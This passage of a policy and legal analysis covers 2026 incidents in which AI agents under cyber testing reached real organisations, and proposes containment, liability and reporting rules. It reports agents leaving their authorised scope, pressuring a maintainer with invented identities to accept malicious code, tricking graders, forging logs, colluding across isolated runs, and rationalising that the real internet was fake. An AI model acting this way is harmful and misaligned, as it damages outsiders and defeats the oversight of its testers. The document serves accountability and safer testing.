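According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

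Nine of the ten runs were by Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs, and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol, which it used in 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do the same elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left online.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended every run within an hour. The tests themselves had no monitor. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the exercise seem impossible without breaking the rules. AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI published all this within about ten days, after telling GitHub, which hosted the project. Google took about seven weeks to publish after hearing from Irregular, and a newspaper reported the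 incident first.

Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Three faulty set-ups in one summer are stronger evidence of one. A developer, a private contractor and a public institute all ran tests that reached outsiders, which weakens every claim to be the right auditor. The NSA has reported nothing similar, but its tests are secret, so the lack of reports proves little. The incidents give some support to regulating software and its users, since weak passwords let Anthropic's models in and a careful maintainer stopped AISI's agent. But Hugging Face faced flaws that nobody knew about and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

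### Measuring whether a model stays in scope

An auditor can test for this behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In September AISI reported on a fully simulated test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (through a supplier's software) that nobody had requested, on targets outside its authorised scope. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

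The figures count only completed attacks, so a weaker model that tried and failed would look better behaved than it was. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Astra was more willing to break the rules. Separate counts of attempts and successes would help, as would a comparison with runs whose instructions clearly list what is off limits.

A model may also behave differently in a simulation than on real networks. In Irregular's environment, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. A model that correctly recognises a simulation may therefore attack targets that it would leave alone in reality, while one that has learned to behave well in tests could do the reverse.

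After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for customers, but testers remove those protections to find out what a model can do, so they need stronger containment than anyone else.

### Criminal law, contract and negligence

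An AI agent can't be a defendant, so any liability falls on people and companies. None of these incidents appears to have reached a court. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about whether affected organisations were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

Criminal law fits these cases badly. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the person must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, not to access Hugging Face's systems, and carelessness is not enough for the basic offence under either law. Executive Order 14409 has a clause on prosecuting AI-aided intrusion, but an executive order cannot change what a prosecutor must prove.

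A prosecutor might argue that the company shares its agents' state of mind, but whether a company can be guilty because of what its software appeared to know is untested. The evidence about the agents' state of mind is also mixed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The outside reviewers who read the agents' written reasoning found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and beyond their task.

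The contract between a developer and its contractor settles which of them pays. Anthropic and Irregular may have agreed in writing which of them had to check that the connection was closed and which would compensate anyone affected, but their contract is private. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as though it alone were responsible. The organisations whose networks its models entered were not parties to the contract and would generally have to rely on other law.

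Victims would most likely sue for negligence. A claimant would have to show that the tester owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused its loss. An unchecked internet connection or an ignored alert would be good evidence that the tester fell below that standard. Recovering the loss would be harder, because American and English courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, and a company that spends a month investigating a break-in may have suffered no other kind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but it excludes claims for the negligent design of software. A developer might argue that this exclusion covers an unsafe model or test environment, and it's hard to predict whether a court would agree.

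The affected company's own security would matter too. A weak password doesn't give anyone permission to enter, but it might reduce the damages.

A customer who runs an agent is in a different position from a tester, because the customer chooses the task and usually controls the network. If a bank's agent breaks into a supplier, the supplier would probably sue the bank first. The bank could then try to recover the money from the developer, though the developer's terms of service may limit such claims. The bank's case would be stronger if the developer had measured the model's tendency to leave its authorised scope and not disclosed the result. In AISI's tests, by contrast, AISI chose the instructions and the internet access, so it would probably bear most of the responsibility, rather than Anthropic or OpenAI.

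### Safe harbours for testers

The summer's incidents strengthen Brundage and colleagues' warning that a safe harbour protecting auditors too broadly from legal action would leave victims with nobody to sue. Some legal protection already exists in the United States, where the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work to find or fix a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. This policy fits a researcher who probes a router to report its faults better than it fits the 2026 tests, which were meant to measure a model, not to improve the security of the organisations it entered. The policy also doesn't stop a victim from suing.

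A safe harbour should protect an auditor who defeats a model's filters from legal claims by the developer, which knows about the test and can negotiate its conditions. It should not block claims by third parties, such as a hospital whose network the test damages, because they never agreed to the risk. Lawmakers could still encourage openness by reducing fines for auditors who report accidents promptly, as long as those harmed keep their right to compensation.

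### Regulators and the duty to report

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The agency could use its powers over deceptive business practices to examine whether companies contained their models as well as they claimed. For a first offence, it would normally seek a binding order rather than a fine.

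Britain's data protection regulator said in August that it was aware of the incidents and was "monitoring developments closely", according to ITPro's *Reports*. Its interest would depend on whether the models had reached personal data, which is mostly unclear from the public accounts.

In his October speech, Narayan announced amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover how serious AI incidents and near misses are reported and reviewed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told ITPro that the government was still only considering a duty to report them, and that it might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies.

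A duty to report that fell only on victims would have missed much of what happened in 2026. The organisations that Anthropic reached could not have reported breaches they hadn't noticed. AISI's agents failed in their worst attempts, so the tester knew far more about those near misses than anyone else. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents controlled its package server, six days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. That was also a near miss of a sort, and a regulator who had received a report of it might have asked why the tests were restarting on 7 July.

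A central record would also reveal connections between incidents that no single company can see. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe an exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. None of them identifies the organisation, so outsiders can't tell whether several companies' models attacked the same one.

A parliamentary committee has gone further than the government. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses that the committee found in British law, including inadequate liability arrangements and the lack of compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to pause high-risk training and testing. The separation is useful here because AISI would otherwise receive reports about its own tests.

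Existing reporting duties elsewhere have gaps. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days, but the definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify. The EU's AI Act also includes a duty to report serious incidents, but it is unclear whether this covers a research model that was never for sale, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

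### The outside review of the Hugging Face incident

The best outside account of any of these incidents comes from two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack.

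The review also gave a different explanation for the attack. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) said the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the automatic marker worked. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way, as perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's are, and were looking for a way to trick the marker into passing them. OpenAI's report, published on the same day as the review, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

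The reviewers had good access in several respects. They saw about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke to nine researchers. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had sent them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the shared message board. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but twice invited them back when the first data proved too limited. The reviewers revised the report substantially each time, so a two-day review would have been much less reliable.

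The reviewers also couldn't question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they can't rule out deliberate deception. The agents had also forged small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as experiments.

OpenAI did not pay for the review, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of computing. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it suggested changes to emphasis and tone. The reviewers kept the right to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they say it removed nothing important beyond the omissions marked in the text. That right is a useful protection, but it is weaker than the freedom to publish.

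The agreed scope limited the review more than the redactions did. The review covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. It left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation, its planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. METR's proposal for such investigations, as summarised by The Decoder, includes tracing misbehaviour to specific training runs and checking whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The training question was promising because, according to OpenAI's report, the research agents had trained while others were already using the package server to communicate.

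The review is a good model for investigating agents' behaviour. It does much less to establish who was accountable, because the reviewers couldn't ask why staff let the run continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. Official air-accident investigators choose their own questions, can demand evidence and don't need the airline's permission to publish. AI companies could grant similar rights by contract before an incident, when they don't yet know what an investigator would find. Anthropic and AISI both planned METR reviews of their own incidents, which is a lot of work for an organisation with a few dozen staff that also tests these companies' models.

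### Rules for anyone who runs a test

Each rule below is based on something that went wrong in 2026. The rules would apply equally to developers, contractors, AISI, the NSA and any private auditor.

| Subject | Rule | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Block outside connections by default, with at least two independent barriers. Someone who did not build the environment tries to get out of it before the runs begin. | Nobody noticed Irregular's open connection; OpenAI's agents got out through one shared server |
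| Authorised scope | List the permitted systems in the agent's instructions and enforce the list on the network. Check fictional names against real ones, and confirm that the exercise has a permitted solution. | Real organisations shared names with fictional targets; agents with impossible exercises looked for other ways to pass |
| Logging | Keep records where the agents can't alter them, and monitor the runs as they happen. | OpenAI's agents forged some records; AISI had no monitor watching its tests |
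| Stopping | The person on duty must stop a run if a suspected escape can't be ruled out within 30 minutes. Someone outside the test team approves any restart. | OpenAI let a run continue in June and restarted its tests in July |
| Disclosure | Warn affected organisations and other users of the same environment within 24 hours, and a regulator within 72. Publish an account within 30 days. | Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations; the public heard about Google's case seven weeks after Google did |

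The first two disclosure limits match the early deadlines in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A tester may not fully understand an incident after 24 hours, but an affected company needs only enough information to change its passwords and start investigating. Publication could wait longer if the details would expose an unpatched flaw.

Strict containment makes tests less realistic. AISI wanted its agents to download tools, as a human attacker would. It could instead offer them approved tools on an internal server, but OpenAI's package server was meant to do much the same job and became the way out of the test environment. Any such server has to be as secure as the environment's outer boundary, and the tester should assume that the agents will attack it.

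The contract for each test should name the person responsible for every rule. Anthropic and Irregular both knew how to close an internet connection, and each could reasonably have thought that the other had done so. Smaller testing firms may lack the money to build an environment this secure. A developer could lend them one, but the developer might then be able to watch the tests and learn the tasks. A shared facility under a public body would avoid that problem. Whoever owns the environment, a developer should see evidence that it is secure before handing over a model with the filters off. An accreditation body such as CREST could require the same evidence before approving a testing firm.
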